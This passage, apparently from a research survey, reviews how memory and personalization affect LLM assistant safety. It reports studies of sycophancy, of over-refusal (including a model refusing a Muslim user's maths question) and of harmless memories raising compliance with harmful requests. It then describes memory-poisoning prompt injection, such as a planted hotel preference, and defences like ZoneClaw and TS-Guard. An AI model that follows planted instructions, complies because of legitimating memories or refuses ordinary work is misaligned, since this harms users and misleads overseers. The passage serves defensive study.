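| None | 34.3% | 79.5% | 2.6% |
| Anti-sycophancy method | 34.7% | 72.0% | 3.4% |
| Self-ReCheck | 24.8% | 77.1% | 5.2% |
| MemGate | 35.2% | 78.4% | 3.2% |
| MemAdapter | 29.7% | 54.1% | 3.6% |

MemAdapter is the only method here that greatly reduced sycophancy, and it caused few extra failures to use helpful memories. Self-ReCheck was better at preventing leakage. At these rates, the best method again differs between the two invented mixes. MemAdapter does best for the planner, with 113 failures compared with 135 for no method. Self-ReCheck does best for the reference tool, with 281 failures compared with 295 for MemAdapter and 357 for no method.

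Ning and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6-sol on MemSyco-Bench. MemAdapter raised its average accuracy with all five memory systems, by 3 to 40 points, but accuracy on personal recommendations fell with three of them, by up to 9 points. MemAdapter's three stages also make every answer slower and more expensive. The extra computation doesn't explain the whole benefit, because three rounds of ordinary reflection improved DeepSeek-V4-Flash less than MemAdapter did. Even with MemAdapter, sycophancy remained above 50% on PersistBench.

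### When harmless memories excuse harmful requests

Memories can also weaken refusals by making a harmful request look reasonable, an effect called intent legitimation. For example, if a user who often talks about hiking asks how to start an uncontrolled fire, the assistant might treat it as a question about campfires.

In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) built PS-Bench to measure how stored memories affect models' responses to harmful requests. They gave five models harmful requests in eight categories, first without memories and then with memories from ordinary conversations, using five memory systems. None of the memories contained anything malicious. The average attack success rate rose for every combination of model and memory system, by between 15.8% and 243.7% relative to the baseline without memories. The smallest increase was from 23.1% to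 26.8%, for GPT-4o-mini with Mem0, and the largest was from 9.0% to 30.9%, for DeepSeek-V3.2 with LDAgent.

When Guo and colleagues added harmless conversations about a single theme, such as money worries or loneliness, to the model's memory, attack success rose mainly for harmful requests related to that theme. The nurse's notes about debt might therefore increase the model's compliance with a request about fraud more than with one about weapons.

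They also rewrote harmful requests to sound like something a particular user would ask. Without memory, the rewritten requests were about as successful as the originals, but with memory they were much more successful. In one set of tests, the increase was largest for a user who had lost close family and friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support.

#### What happens inside the model

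Guo and colleagues looked for the cause in the internal activity of Qwen3-8B. They ran clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests through the model and found the direction along which its internal representations of the two kinds differed most. The PS-Bench requests landed near the harmful end without memory, but moved towards the harmless end when the prompt included retrieved memories.

This fits the idea that memories change how the model interprets the user's intent. The shift alone doesn't prove it, though, because adding any harmless text might move the representation in the same direction. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Changing only a model's internal estimate of the user's intent, from hostile to benign, cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 62%, while changing unrelated user attributes did not have this effect.

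#### Detect and remind

Guo and colleagues propose a defence that leaves the memories in place. Before answering, the agent identifies any retrieved memory that could make the request seem legitimate. It then adds a short reminder not to use personal information to justify, soften or normalize a dangerous request. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, whose stateless attack success rate was 23.1%. The recall score measures how well its answers matched the correct ones on LoCoMo.

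| Memory system | Attack success | Recall score |
|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 28.7% → 19.6% | 44.2 → 44.9 |
| MemU | 28.5% → 19.4% | 34.7 → 34.1 |
| A-Mem | 29.7% → 24.1% | 30.0 → 24.4 |

On MemOS, the reminder made the model safer without reducing recall. On A-Mem, it helped less and the recall score fell by 18.6%. Guo and colleagues suggest this may be because the systems format memories differently. With MemOS and MemU, attack success fell below the stateless rate, so the reminder must have done more than cancel the effect of the memories. It may have made the model more cautious in general, which could also have led it to refuse more harmless requests.

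#### Newer models

PS-Bench tested older models, such as GPT-4o-mini from 2024. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on more recent ones. They describe the memories as planted by a user who intends to misuse them later, but the memories look harmless, as in PS-Bench. Across four memory systems, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 11.2–14.0% for GPT-5.1, from 2.0% to 8.3–11.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 0% to 17.5–22.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

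Two of these models answered none of the harmful requests without memory, so a safety test without memory would have missed the problem. Newer models have replaced all three, and these results don't establish whether the newer ones have the same weakness. In the same kind of test, MemGate cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o-mini in OpenClaw from 16.8% to 4.4%. That test needs repeating with a current model because MemGate did poorly in the later leakage test.

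A stricter option would be to decide whether a request is acceptable before the model reads any memories, and then use the memories only to tailor the answer if the request passes. The assistant could then give the nurse a more technical explanation of insulin doses because of his job, but it couldn't use his stored job to justify an answer it would refuse to give a stranger. The drawback is that he would have to explain any legitimate clinical reason for asking in the conversation. The first check would also miss requests that are harmless from most people but dangerous for him, so the assistant would need a second check that considers his history.

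## Adapting safeguards to the user's circumstances

If an assistant runs one check without the user's history and a second check with it, the developer has to decide which rules belong in each. Fixed rules hold whoever is asking. Variable rules may tighten or loosen with the user's age, health, expertise or verified role. If F is the fixed check and V the variable one, the assistant sends answer y to prompt x from user u only when

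F(x, y) = 1 and V(x, y, u) = 1

The user's circumstances don't appear in F, so nothing in a profile or memory can change its result.

Fixed rules make sense for severe harms to other people, such as a poisoning or an attack with a mass-casualty weapon, while variable rules make sense where the harm depends on who receives the answer. Luo and colleagues' examples of the latter are guidance on medication doses and detailed information about financial risk. In one evening, the nurse could easily ask how to adjust a morphine dose for a patient with kidney failure and then whether to put £3,000 into a leveraged trading account, which multiplies both gains and losses.

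| | Morphine dose | Leveraged trading account |
|---|---|---|
| Default for an unknown adult | General guidance from a standard reference, with the danger signs | A frank account of how people lose money this way |
| What his own word can change | Clinical vocabulary and a shorter answer | A reminder of his debts and past gambling, and no help opening the account until a delay he chose has passed |
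| What a verified role can change | Worked calculations for unusual cases | Nothing |
| What nothing can change | No help with harming a patient | No help with fraud |

The assistant can tighten a rule on the nurse's word alone, because a false claim would only make it more careful with him, but it needs more than his word to loosen a rule when a false claim could hurt someone else. Even a verified role is evidence of his training, not his good intentions, so it never overrides the last row of the table.

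### How much a profile helps

Wu, Sun and colleagues built the PENGUIN benchmark in *Personalized Safety in LLMs* to measure how much knowing a user's circumstances helps a model. Its 14,000 scenarios cover relationships, careers, money, social life, health, education and life decisions. Half come from Reddit posts and half from GPT-4o. Each scenario pairs a question with a profile of up to ten facts, including the user's age, job, finances, mental health, history of self-harm and current emotion.

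Six models answered every question with and without the user's profile. GPT-4o, which always received the profile, rated the answers from 1 to 5 for sensitivity to risk, empathy and fit with the user. The profile raised the average rating from 2.8 to 4.0, or by 43.2%. All six models improved, and the gain ranged from 37.5% to 45.6% across domains.

In one scenario similar to the nurse's, a retired engineer with gambling debts, severe depression and a history of self-harm asks how to find motivation for new hobbies. Without the profile, the model offered ten cheerful tips, such as joining a club, and scored 1.67. With the profile, it recommended mental health care, a support group and debt advice, and scored 4.33.

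The second answer discussed "the user" in the third person, as if writing to a social worker, and the judge still gave it a high score. Two of the three ratings reward empathy and fit, which are hard to achieve for a user the model knows nothing about, so part of the 43.2% reflects personalization rather than reduced harm. GPT-4o's ratings correlated closely with human ratings (0.92 on 350 cases), but the human annotators used the same three criteria.

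*CASTLE* (Jia, Lan et al., 2026) used similar ratings for students aged 7 to 22. The benchmark has 92,908 scenarios in Chinese and English, with 14 student attributes and 15 risks, from academic pressure and cheating to emotional dependence on AI. All 18 models averaged below 2.5 out of 5 without a student profile, while the models tested with one rose above 3.0 in several domains.

Without a profile, GPT-5.2 scored 2.00 in Chinese, the same as the much older GPT-4o, and slightly below GPT-4o in English. The newer model should have done better if the ratings mainly reflected good judgment. More likely, no model can score well when it has no user information to tailor its answer to. The top scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, was also the judge, so its lead is somewhat suspect.

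Both benchmarks suggest that a few facts about the user provide much of the benefit. In CASTLE, telling the model whether a student had recently succeeded or failed raised the average score from 2.18 to 3.90 on a sample of 500 scenarios, more than any other single attribute did. In PENGUIN, information about the user's emotions and mental health helped most.

### Choosing which facts to ask for

If a few facts matter most, an assistant can ask for those instead of collecting a full profile. The most useful facts differ from question to question, though. When Wu, Sun and colleagues limited a model to three facts, always choosing emotion, mental health and self-harm did moderately well but fell short of the best combination for each user. Their method, RAISE, plans its questions in advance, then decides during the conversation when to stop asking.

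The planning stage works as follows:

1. The program takes a sample question from a user with a known profile and hides all ten facts.
2. It picks a fact to reveal, using a score that balances facts that have worked well so far against facts it has rarely tried.
3. It reveals more facts in the same way until it reaches a limit, such as five.
4. GPT-4o rates how safe the resulting answer is, and the program credits that rating to every choice along the path.
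5. After about 300 rounds, the program stores the best order of facts alongside the question.

This procedure is a Monte Carlo tree search. For a possible next fact a, the score in the second step is

Score(a) = Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + N_a)

Q(a) is the average safety rating after revealing a, and π(a) is a small language model's estimate of how relevant a is. N is the number of tries so far across all the candidates, N_a is the number for a alone, and c is a constant that controls how much the program explores.

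Suppose the question is about the trading account, c is 1, and the program has made nine tries. The ratings and estimates here are invented.

| Fact | Average rating Q | Relevance π | Tries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finances | 3.7 | 0.6 | 4 | 3.7 + 0.6 × 3/5 = **4.06** |
| Emotion | 3.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 3.8 + 0.2 × 3/5 = 3.92 |
| Age | 3.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 3.2 + 0.2 × 3/2 = 3.50 |

The program tries finances next, even though emotion has the higher average so far, because the small model considers finances much more relevant.

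When a real user asks something, RAISE finds the most similar stored question and asks the user for the first fact listed for that question. After each reply, a second module checks whether the assistant has enough information to answer safely. If not, the assistant asks for the next fact.

RAISE improved safety scores by up to 31.6% and asked an average of 2.7 questions. A full profile improved them by 43.2%, so if the two figures are comparable, RAISE achieved almost three quarters of the benefit with fewer than three questions on average. For Llama 3 8B, the score rose from 2.85 to 3.55 when the assistant asked questions without the planned order, and to 3.69 with it. Most of that improvement came from asking questions, whatever their order, so a developer could start with a much simpler system that doesn't plan the order.

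GPT-4o rated answers during planning and also judged the main tests, which probably favours RAISE. The answers to RAISE's questions came from benchmark profiles, whereas a real user might not want to discuss self-harm with a chatbot. Wu, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they treat every question as equally burdensome, although people find it much easier to give their age than to discuss self-harm. The ten facts also don't include addiction. To help the nurse, the assistant would have to learn about his gambling through a question about money or mental health, or ask whether he has ever had trouble controlling risky spending.

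### Acting on a fact the model already has

A model that has the relevant fact about a user may still ignore it. U-SafeBench (In et al.), the benchmark behind the earlier zolpidem and beer examples, gave models the user's profile directly. It contains 157 profiles of medical conditions and criminal records, and 1,507 instructions that would be harmful for someone with the matching profile. In another 429 cases, the instruction is harmless because it comes from a general user, such as a healthy man with no criminal record.

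The models refused only 10.3% of requests that threatened the user's physical health, compared with 16.7% of those that threatened mental health and 42.7% of those that might assist a crime. Llama Guard 3 refused only 5.8% overall, which is unsurprising because its categories describe content that is harmful regardless of who the user is.

Splitting the work into two steps helped. The model first listed what it should avoid for this user, then answered with that list in its prompt. Across 15 models, all now old, average refusals of harmful requests rose from 21.3% to 28.0%, while answers to harmless requests fell from 79.8% to 77.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved on both measures, reaching 83.5% and 74.6% respectively, but several models became less safe.

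The harmless cases all come from users without a condition on the list, so the benchmark can't detect a model that needlessly refuses to help people who have one. A model that refused every request from a person with depression would get a perfect score.

*CURATe* (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models remember a danger that the user mentioned earlier in the conversation. A user discloses a severe allergy, phobia, trauma trigger or physical limitation, asks three trivia questions, and then eagerly asks whether to do something that conflicts with it. A model passes if it clearly takes the danger into account, even if it doesn't advise against the activity. The study tested ten models on 337 such cases in each of five versions.

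The average pass rate was 75.1% when only the user was involved. It fell to 52.7% when the user mentioned one other person who loved the activity, and to 43.2% when the user mentioned three. Mentioning three people with unrelated preferences lowered it much less, so the drop came from the conflict between other people's preferences and the user's safety rather than from the longer conversation. For example, a model could recommend pad thai because the user's partner loves it, despite the user's peanut allergy. The nurse might run into the same problem if he says that three colleagues are joining a betting syndicate and want him to join too.

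Adding one sentence to the user's prompt largely fixed this. In the version with two other people, six models passed 47.8% of cases normally, 51.5% when the user told them to be helpful and harmless, and 94.6% when the user asked them to consider personal risks, sensitivities and constraints. But the danger was relevant in every case, so the test couldn't show whether models would also raise it when it was irrelevant, such as mentioning an allergy when the user asked about train times. The experiments with stored memories showed that encouraging a model to use personal facts can also make it use them in the wrong places. The judge, Llama 3.1 405B, was also the best-performing model.

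### Why context helps in one test and hurts in another

PENGUIN found that personal context makes answers safer, but PS-Bench found that adding harmless memories to harmful requests makes models comply more often. The two results are compatible because they concern different harms. PENGUIN measures whether an answer to an ordinary question suits the vulnerable person who asked it, while PS-Bench measures whether a model carries out a request that it should refuse from anyone.

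The same note about a user can reveal the risk in one request and hide it in another. Suppose the assistant remembers that the user is a nurse who works nights. If he asks whether he can double his sleeping tablets after a bad week, the note helps the assistant recognize that he is exhausted and may have easy access to drugs. If he asks which overdose a coroner would miss, the note makes a sinister question look like professional curiosity.

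PENGUIN's ratings don't measure compliance with dangerous requests, so they would not show whether memory increases it. The requests in PS-Bench are harmful whoever makes them, so its results would not show the safety gained from knowing a user's circumstances. A developer who ran only PENGUIN would therefore add more memory, while one who ran only PS-Bench would remove it.

In the notation above, PENGUIN tests V and PS-Bench tests F. The remedy is to run the fixed check before the model reads any memories, which keeps u out of F, and then to use the memories for V. This order follows from the two findings, but neither benchmark tested it. The fixed check would also need to cover the whole conversation, since users can spread a dangerous request over several messages.

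Personal context can also make agents worse at harmless tasks, which neither benchmark measures, so V needs its own test for needless caution.

### Guardrails that follow the conversation

A user's profile can also guide a separate guardrail, which is useful when an assistant takes actions as well as writing answers. *PSG-Agent* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent could harm an impulsive investor without any single step looking dangerous. The agent starts with conservative advice, picks up the user's optimism over several turns, shows examples of high returns, and finally proposes and carries out an aggressive trade.

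PSG-Agent surrounds an existing agent with several checks and needs no training. If the nurse asked such an agent to open the trading account, the checks would run in this order:

1. A profile miner reads his past chats and current request. It records facts such as his health, finances and mood, with a confidence score for each, and marks the rest as unknown.
2. An input guard rates the risk from 0 to 100 and chooses whether to allow the request, allow it with limits, refuse it with an alternative, or refuse it outright. It also writes rules for this request, such as "no leveraged products".
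3. A plan monitor compares the agent's plan with those rules and tightens it or sends it back.
4. A tool firewall enforces the limits whenever the agent uses a tool, for example by blocking a transfer to the broker.
5. A response guard edits or blocks the final text, and a memory guardian decides what the guardrail may store from the case.

The risk of an action a is a weighted sum over different kinds of harm:

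R(a | U, C) = Σ w_d · r_d(a | U, C)

U is the profile, C is the conversation history, r_d is the risk of harm d, and w_d is the weight given to that harm. Suppose financial loss has a weight of 0.6 and psychological harm a weight of 0.4. If opening the account carries risks of 0.3 and 0.1 for a typical adult, the weighted total is 0.22. If the risks are 0.7 and 0.5 for the nurse, the total is 0.62. A developer who required extra checks for totals above 0.5 would stop the nurse and let the typical adult continue.

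The researchers tested PSG-Agent on about 2,900 requests, each labelled "allow" or "refuse" for a particular user. They wrote 132 examples by hand and generated the rest with GPT-4o. Human experts rated a sample of 200 labels and gave 86% of them the highest rating.

| Guardrail | Correct decisions | Share of risky requests it refused | Share of its refusals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 58.3% | 15.3% | 92.3% |
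| GPT-4o with the request only | 61.9% | 24.8% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o with the chat history | 61.7% | 24.6% | 87.4% |
| PSG-Agent | 79.7% | 61.6% | 93.9% |

Giving GPT-4o the chat history made no difference, so the gain seems to come from turning the history into explicit facts and rules. PSG-Agent still allowed 38.4% of the requests it should have refused. The profile miner was 89% accurate on health, which people often mentioned directly in the chats. It was only 61% accurate on personality and emotion, which makes those inferences a weak basis for deciding that someone is too impulsive to trade.

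Almost half of the test requests were risky, which makes refusals look more reliable than they would be in daily use. The figures imply that PSG-Agent wrongly refused about 4% of acceptable requests. If only ten requests in 1,000 were risky, it would correctly refuse about six of them but also refuse about 40 acceptable ones. A warning or a follow-up question would therefore be a better default than a refusal, except where a mistake would be very harmful. The main comparison also covers only one decision per case, so it provides little evidence that PSG-Agent catches risks that build up over many turns.

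### Age checks and verified roles

Age is a simpler basis than personality for varying the rules between users, because the law already treats minors differently in many situations. A provider can ask for a date of birth, which a child can easily falsify, or for an identity document, which is more reliable but more intrusive. It can also estimate age from behaviour.

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The system estimates age from signals such as the user's stated age, the account's age and the times of day when the user is active. ChatGPT applies stricter content rules to users predicted to be under 18, and adults misclassified as minors can verify their age to lift these rules. Activity times are a poor clue for someone like the nurse, who is often awake at four in the morning. OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, require a parent and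 teenager to link their accounts. The parent can then set quiet hours or turn off memory, among other options.

Even a fairly accurate age estimate misclassifies many people. Suppose a tenth of accounts belong to minors, and a system detects 90% of them but also flags 5% of adults. Out of 1,000 accounts, it misses 10 minors and flags 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the flagged accounts belong to adults. Lowering the threshold would catch more minors but restrict more adults. A provider should therefore publish both error rates, preferably for different groups of users, since a single accuracy figure can hide either kind of mistake.

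Providers can also loosen safeguards for users whose roles they have verified. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, announced in February 2026, lets security professionals verify their identity to get less restricted help with defensive work. A similar scheme for nurses could check names against a professional register, but the provider would also have to confirm that the user is the nurse listed. The permission should expire with the registration and cover only subjects relevant to nursing, since registration is not evidence of expertise in other fields, such as trading.

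### Unequal treatment by stated identity

A model that adapts its answers to the user may also respond to facts about the user that should make no difference. Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024) tested this in *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* by telling models that the user had one of 31 identities, covering religion, race, gender, age, disability, sexuality and politics. They measured how often the models refused unsafe prompts and how accurately the models answered ordinary questions.

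Stating any user identity made GPT-3.5 refuse more unsafe prompts, though the increase varied by identity. Most identities also made it less accurate at general knowledge and maths. Across models, saying that the user was a minor typically increased refusals, which is reasonable. When the user was identified as Muslim, one model refused a maths problem about the profit from renovating a house, on the grounds that the question promoted illegal activity.

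They summarized the unevenness in one number:

PB = √(average of ‖f(u) − μ‖²)

Here f(u) is the pair of safety and accuracy scores for identity u, and μ is the average pair across identities. If one group gets scores of 96 and 70 and another gets 92 and 64, the average is 94 and 67, and each group is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6 points, from it. For the larger open models in the test, PB ranged from 1.63 to 4.76. A PB of zero would mean equal treatment, but that isn't always the right target, because a model that is properly stricter with children has a higher PB.

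The models are now old, and the exact figures are a poor guide to how current ones behave. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* tested newer agents and found that they did worse work for people who disclosed a mental health condition, which suggests that the problem has not disappeared. A provider can test for it by sending the same request with only the user's identity changed. The answers should differ only where a published rule justifies the difference. For example, a child might get a different answer about alcohol, but a Muslim user should always get the same answer to an arithmetic question as anyone else.

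### Should safeguards depend on the user at all?

Rules that vary with the user's circumstances depend on unreliable information, since anyone can claim to be a nurse. A critic could therefore accept all of this evidence and still prefer one set of rules for everyone. Requiring proof of every claim would solve this problem but make the assistant tedious to use. It is better to require proof only when a false claim could endanger other people, as in the morphine example. Most of what the nurse wants from his job title, such as brief answers in clinical language, is harmless to give to an impostor.

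Stereotyping is a harder objection to answer. In one U-SafeBench case, a model is supposed to refuse the question "What's the best way to start a fire quickly?" if the user has a conviction for arson. That person may be going camping. A conviction raises the probability of a bad motive, but refusing prevents very little harm, because the answer is printed on boxes of firelighters, and it punishes someone indefinitely for a past offence. Jia and colleagues warn that people in schools could similarly use student profiles to label students.

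Under a fair rule, the system would use a sensitive fact only if the user stated it, it bears directly on the request, and acting on it mainly protects that user. The nurse's gambling note meets these conditions for the trading account, but the arson conviction does not, and neither would a guess that the nurse is impulsive. Because this rule will sometimes miss a real arsonist, the fixed check still has to catch requests that reveal an intention to commit arson.

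Verification can also exclude people with a good reason to ask. A daughter giving morphine to her dying father at home may need dosing information as urgently as a nurse does, but she isn't on any professional register. Others have no identity document or don't want to show one to a technology company. The default answer therefore has to include the information that keeps people safe, such as the signs of an overdose and whom to call, and verification should only add technical detail.

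Adapting safeguards this way requires more personal data, which conflicts with the case for collecting less. RAISE reduces the conflict by asking for a few facts only when they matter, and an assistant could discard the replies after answering. For age or profession, a third party could confirm only that the user is over 18 or a registered nurse, without sharing a name or document. The provider would still learn that one fact, and the third party could become a target for data thieves, so neither method eliminates the privacy risk.

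Users will also learn to get around these safeguards. After a refusal, they can open a new chat and claim a different job, or use a jailbreak. In U-SafeBench, a prompt that told models not to use the language of refusal cut their average safety score from 21.3% to 8.9%. Checks outside the model are harder to manipulate through conversation, and users gain nothing by lying about who they are when a rule is the same for everyone. But the nurse can always hide his gambling by opening a chat without memory, and preventing this would require monitoring him far more closely than most adults would accept.

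Honest users may adapt too. If people find that mentioning depression gets them worse help with a spreadsheet, they will stop mentioning it, and the assistant won't have that information when they ask about sleeping tablets and it matters. A variable rule works only if disclosure usually gets the user a better answer. For the nurse, that means clearly explaining leverage and the interest he is paying on his debt, and reminding him of the delay he asked for, rather than refusing to talk about money.

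## Protecting memory and connected tools from tampering

The safeguards so far rely on the assistant's notes about the nurse being genuine, but an attacker can plant false ones, which is called memory poisoning. A user's honest mistake can do similar damage, but an attacker chooses the wording and the target to gain something.

Suppose the nurse asks an assistant to compare hotels near a training course. One of the pages it reads contains a false statement that he prefers prepaid rooms from a seller called Norvane Stays. He books nothing that day, but the assistant saves the statement with his other travel preferences. Three months later he asks for a room near a conference, and the assistant pays Norvane in advance.

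### How outside text becomes a lasting preference

A language model receives instructions and reading material as one run of text, so it can mistake a sentence on a web page for an instruction from the user. Prompt injection attacks exploit this by planting instructions in web pages, emails, shared documents and chat messages. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on delegating work to agents, cites a Gray Swan test of 13 leading models in which every model followed some planted instructions. The success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% over 272,000 attacks. Even at 0.5%, an assistant would follow one in every 200 planted instructions on average.

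With memory, the attack can take effect much later. Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ZoneClaw*, write the starting context of a new session as

C = W ∥ u

W is the agent's stored memory, u is the user's new request, and ∥ means the software joins them end to end. The false hotel preference enters W during the first session. By the time of the conference booking, the page is no longer open and u is innocent, but W still contains the planted sentence alongside preferences the nurse actually stated.

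A bad answer usually affects one conversation, and the user may notice it. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) describes poisoned memory as more dangerous because it persists, works repeatedly and is hard to trace once the original text is gone.

To measure how much influence a stored sentence has, Ma and colleagues planted a harmless one recommending a short section on risks and assumptions in written work. GPT-5.5 added the section in 14 of 30 office tasks, and in none when the sentence was absent. The number fell to zero when the user directly told the model not to add the section, and to four when a rule in memory prohibited unrequested additions. The nurse could try either remedy, but he can't forbid a preference he doesn't know about, and the model sometimes ignores the general rule.

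### Keep outside claims apart from the user's wishes

Besides the speaker and the date, each note should carry a label with the page or message it came from and whether the user confirmed it. The software should write this label, not the model, because an attacker could put a false source in the text the model reads. Ma and colleagues describe a system, TMA-NM, that ties a note's authority to the channel it arrived through.

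A label only helps if the rest of the system uses it. The simplest rule is that a web page can supply facts about hotels but not about what the nurse wants. It would miss text that he pastes into the chat himself, since the software would record it as his own message.

ZoneClaw, the defence that Ma and colleagues designed for OpenClaw, divides memory into three zones. The user writes the policy zone, and no part of the agent can edit it. The trusted zone holds facts that the user confirmed or that the system checked against approved sources. Everything else from outside goes into the untrusted zone with its source. Four processes share the work:

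1. The Observer reads outside material and can write only to the untrusted zone.
2. The Gatekeeper compares each claim with the policy and trusted zones. It moves a claim into trusted memory only if they support it.
3. The Planner divides the user's request into tasks, without access to the untrusted zone.
4. The Executor carries out those tasks, also without access to the untrusted zone.

In the hotel example, the Observer would save the claim about Norvane. The Gatekeeper would find nothing in the nurse's confirmed preferences to support it, so the Executor would book the conference room without using the claim.

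Ma and colleagues tested ZoneClaw against four attacks that planted a claim in one session to influence how the agent did an ordinary task in the next. Two added an action the user hadn't requested, such as copying an extra recipient on an email. The other two steered the agent to a false source of information, in one case through a marketplace listing. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 372 of 480 trials across Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Plus. With ZoneClaw, they succeeded in six, all on GLM-5.2 or Qwen3.7-Plus, and the agent completed the user's task in 458.

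ZoneClaw achieves this while still adding new information to memory. In a separate test, the Gatekeeper moved three harmless facts into trusted memory in all 30 trials, and never moved a malicious instruction there in another 30 trials. It also withstood 30 attacks by simulated attackers who knew its design. Some of them planted fake approval for their claim, and others split it into pieces that each looked harmless.

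The defence's designers ran these tests themselves, with 15 trials for each combination of attack, setting and model. Their prototype enforces the separation through prompts and add-on software rather than the computer's file permissions, so a flaw in that software could let an outside claim through.

### Screen entries on writing and again on reading

A screening program can check each proposed note for signs of an attack. Ma and colleagues adapted one such program, Watcher, and three other defences to their memory tests. The table shows each defence's results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, out of 60 trials per column. The last column covers only the attacks that add an action, because a successful attack of the other kind automatically makes the answer wrong.

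| Defence | Unrequested action taken | False source used | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 48 | 59 |
| Watcher: reviews each write to memory | 34 | 48 | 56 |
| PrivSep: one agent reads, another acts on its summary | 23 | 37 | 52 |
| ClawGuard: checks tool calls against rules for the task | 28 | 44 | 50 |
| MELON: blocks calls that the outside text would prompt even without the user's request | 45 | 52 | 59 |
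| ZoneClaw | 0 | 0 | 55 |

Watcher stopped some unrequested actions but had no effect on false sources. The planted text resembled a routine update, so a screen for malicious content would have little to detect. A false hotel preference would be at least as hard to spot, because people do have favourite hotels. The four rival defences might perform better in their original forms, since Ma and colleagues had to adapt them to a new setting.

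A stricter screen can block a lot of useful work. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a prompt-injection detector on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with 629 attacked versions. The detector cut attack success for a GPT-4o agent from 24.3% to 5.0%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 71.1% to 40.6%.

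When the assistant checks a note again at retrieval, it has more information to compare the note with. If the nurse has chosen refundable rooms on his last four trips, a note that he prefers to prepay doesn't fit the pattern. Pieces that looked harmless separately may also appear together at retrieval.

An experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that a late check can help but isn't dependable. When they removed the Gatekeeper's comparison with trusted memory, the Gatekeeper let attackers' claims through in 46 of 60 trials, but the attacks succeeded in only five. When they removed the Gatekeeper altogether and copied every claim into trusted memory, 34 of 60 attacks succeeded.

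### Give each user a separate store

An attacker may also be another user of the same assistant. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey, cites work in which ordinary users poisoned an agent's memory just by sending it queries. If the ward shares one assistant and its memory, a colleague's message could plant a preference that later affects the nurse's bookings.

Giving each person a separate memory store, which privacy already requires, also limits this damage because a poisoned note affects only that person. But separate stores make useful sharing harder. A couple who want the assistant to plan their holiday would need a shared travel store, and either of them could then add a bad note to it.

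Giving each user a separate memory doesn't limit which of the agent's tools they can use. If everyone on a hospital ward can message an agent that holds the department's payment card, any of them can ask it to spend money.

### Keep a history that allows reversal

Some planted notes will get past every check, so the system should record each change to memory, what the change replaced, and which later notes drew on it. If the nurse discovers the Norvane payment, he can trace the preference to a hotel page he never endorsed and delete that preference.

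Restoring the whole memory to its state before the hotel search would be simpler, but he would lose three months of genuine preferences. Selective removal would keep those preferences, but it requires finding every copy, as a deletion request does. In Mao and colleagues' experiments with dubious claims made by users themselves, agents could save a claim in a user profile, a general memory or a reusable skill (a set of instructions for a type of task).

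A history also conflicts with privacy, because it preserves what users delete. If the nurse asks the assistant to forget his gambling, the system has to erase it from old versions too. Deleting old versions after a few months would be a reasonable compromise, although a planted note could stay dormant for longer than that. Restoring an old version also can't reverse a payment that has already been made.

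### Limit what the assistant can do

Poisoned memory becomes more dangerous when an assistant can use tools, which are programs that let it search, send messages or spend money. Under the principle of least privilege, an assistant has only the access that its current task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies this at several levels, which would work as follows for the conference booking:

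- The assistant can use hotel search and payment tools, but not email.
- It can't pay while it is still comparing rooms.
- It can pay only the hotel the nurse chose, up to £150.
- The payment tool returns a confirmation number and no card details.
- If it hands the train search to a second agent, that agent gets no access to payments.

#### AgenTRIM

AgenTRIM automates part of this. Before an agent is deployed, the software finds all the agent's tools, runs them to check what they do, and labels those that change something as high-risk and those that only read as low-risk. It also rewrites the tools' descriptions, since an attacker can hide instructions there.

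Each time the agent proposes a step, AgenTRIM decides which tools it can use. If the step needs only low-risk tools, the agent can use any of them. If it needs only high-risk tools, the agent gets just those, and a separate model judges each call against a summary of the task so far. If the step needs both, the agent does the low-risk reading first and has to propose the high-risk call again later.

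With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AgenTRIM cut attack success from 24.3% to 2.3% and raised completion of ordinary tasks from 71.1% to 77.1%. Much of the gain in completion probably comes from the task summaries, because completion dropped noticeably when Betser and colleagues removed them. Under attack, completion rose overall but fell from 76.5% to 72.4% for banking and from 60.9% to 58.9% for messaging. The agent also took about 1.85 times as long and cost twice as much to run.

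Most of the remaining successes came from one attack that only asked the agent to visit a website. AgenTRIM classified that as harmless reading, and the attack worked about half the time. Labelling every tool high-risk would send page visits to the judge, but in Betser and colleagues' tests the agent then completed substantially fewer tasks.

#### TS-Guard

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents TS-Guard, a guardrail model that checks every tool call before it runs. TS-Guard reads the user's request and everything the agent has done so far, then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the proposed call stems from an attack, and how safe the call is. In training, it lost a third of its reward for each wrong judgment.

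TS-Guard caught 89.5% of the unsafe calls in a set of 1,220 tool calls from AgentDojo. Its published scores imply that it also flagged about 64 of the 868 safe calls, or 7%. GPT-4o, used the same way, caught every unsafe call but flagged about 540 safe ones, which would make an assistant almost unusable.

A 7% false alarm rate is still a problem if every alarm ends the task. If errors are independent, a task of ten safe calls has just over a 50% chance of at least one false alarm. Mou and colleagues' companion method, TS-Flow, therefore returns TS-Guard's reasoning to the agent so that it can try a different action. The table shows the effect on a GPT-4o agent under attack.

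| Response to a flagged call | Attack success | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| Stop the task | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Explain the problem and continue | 1.2% | 42.8% |

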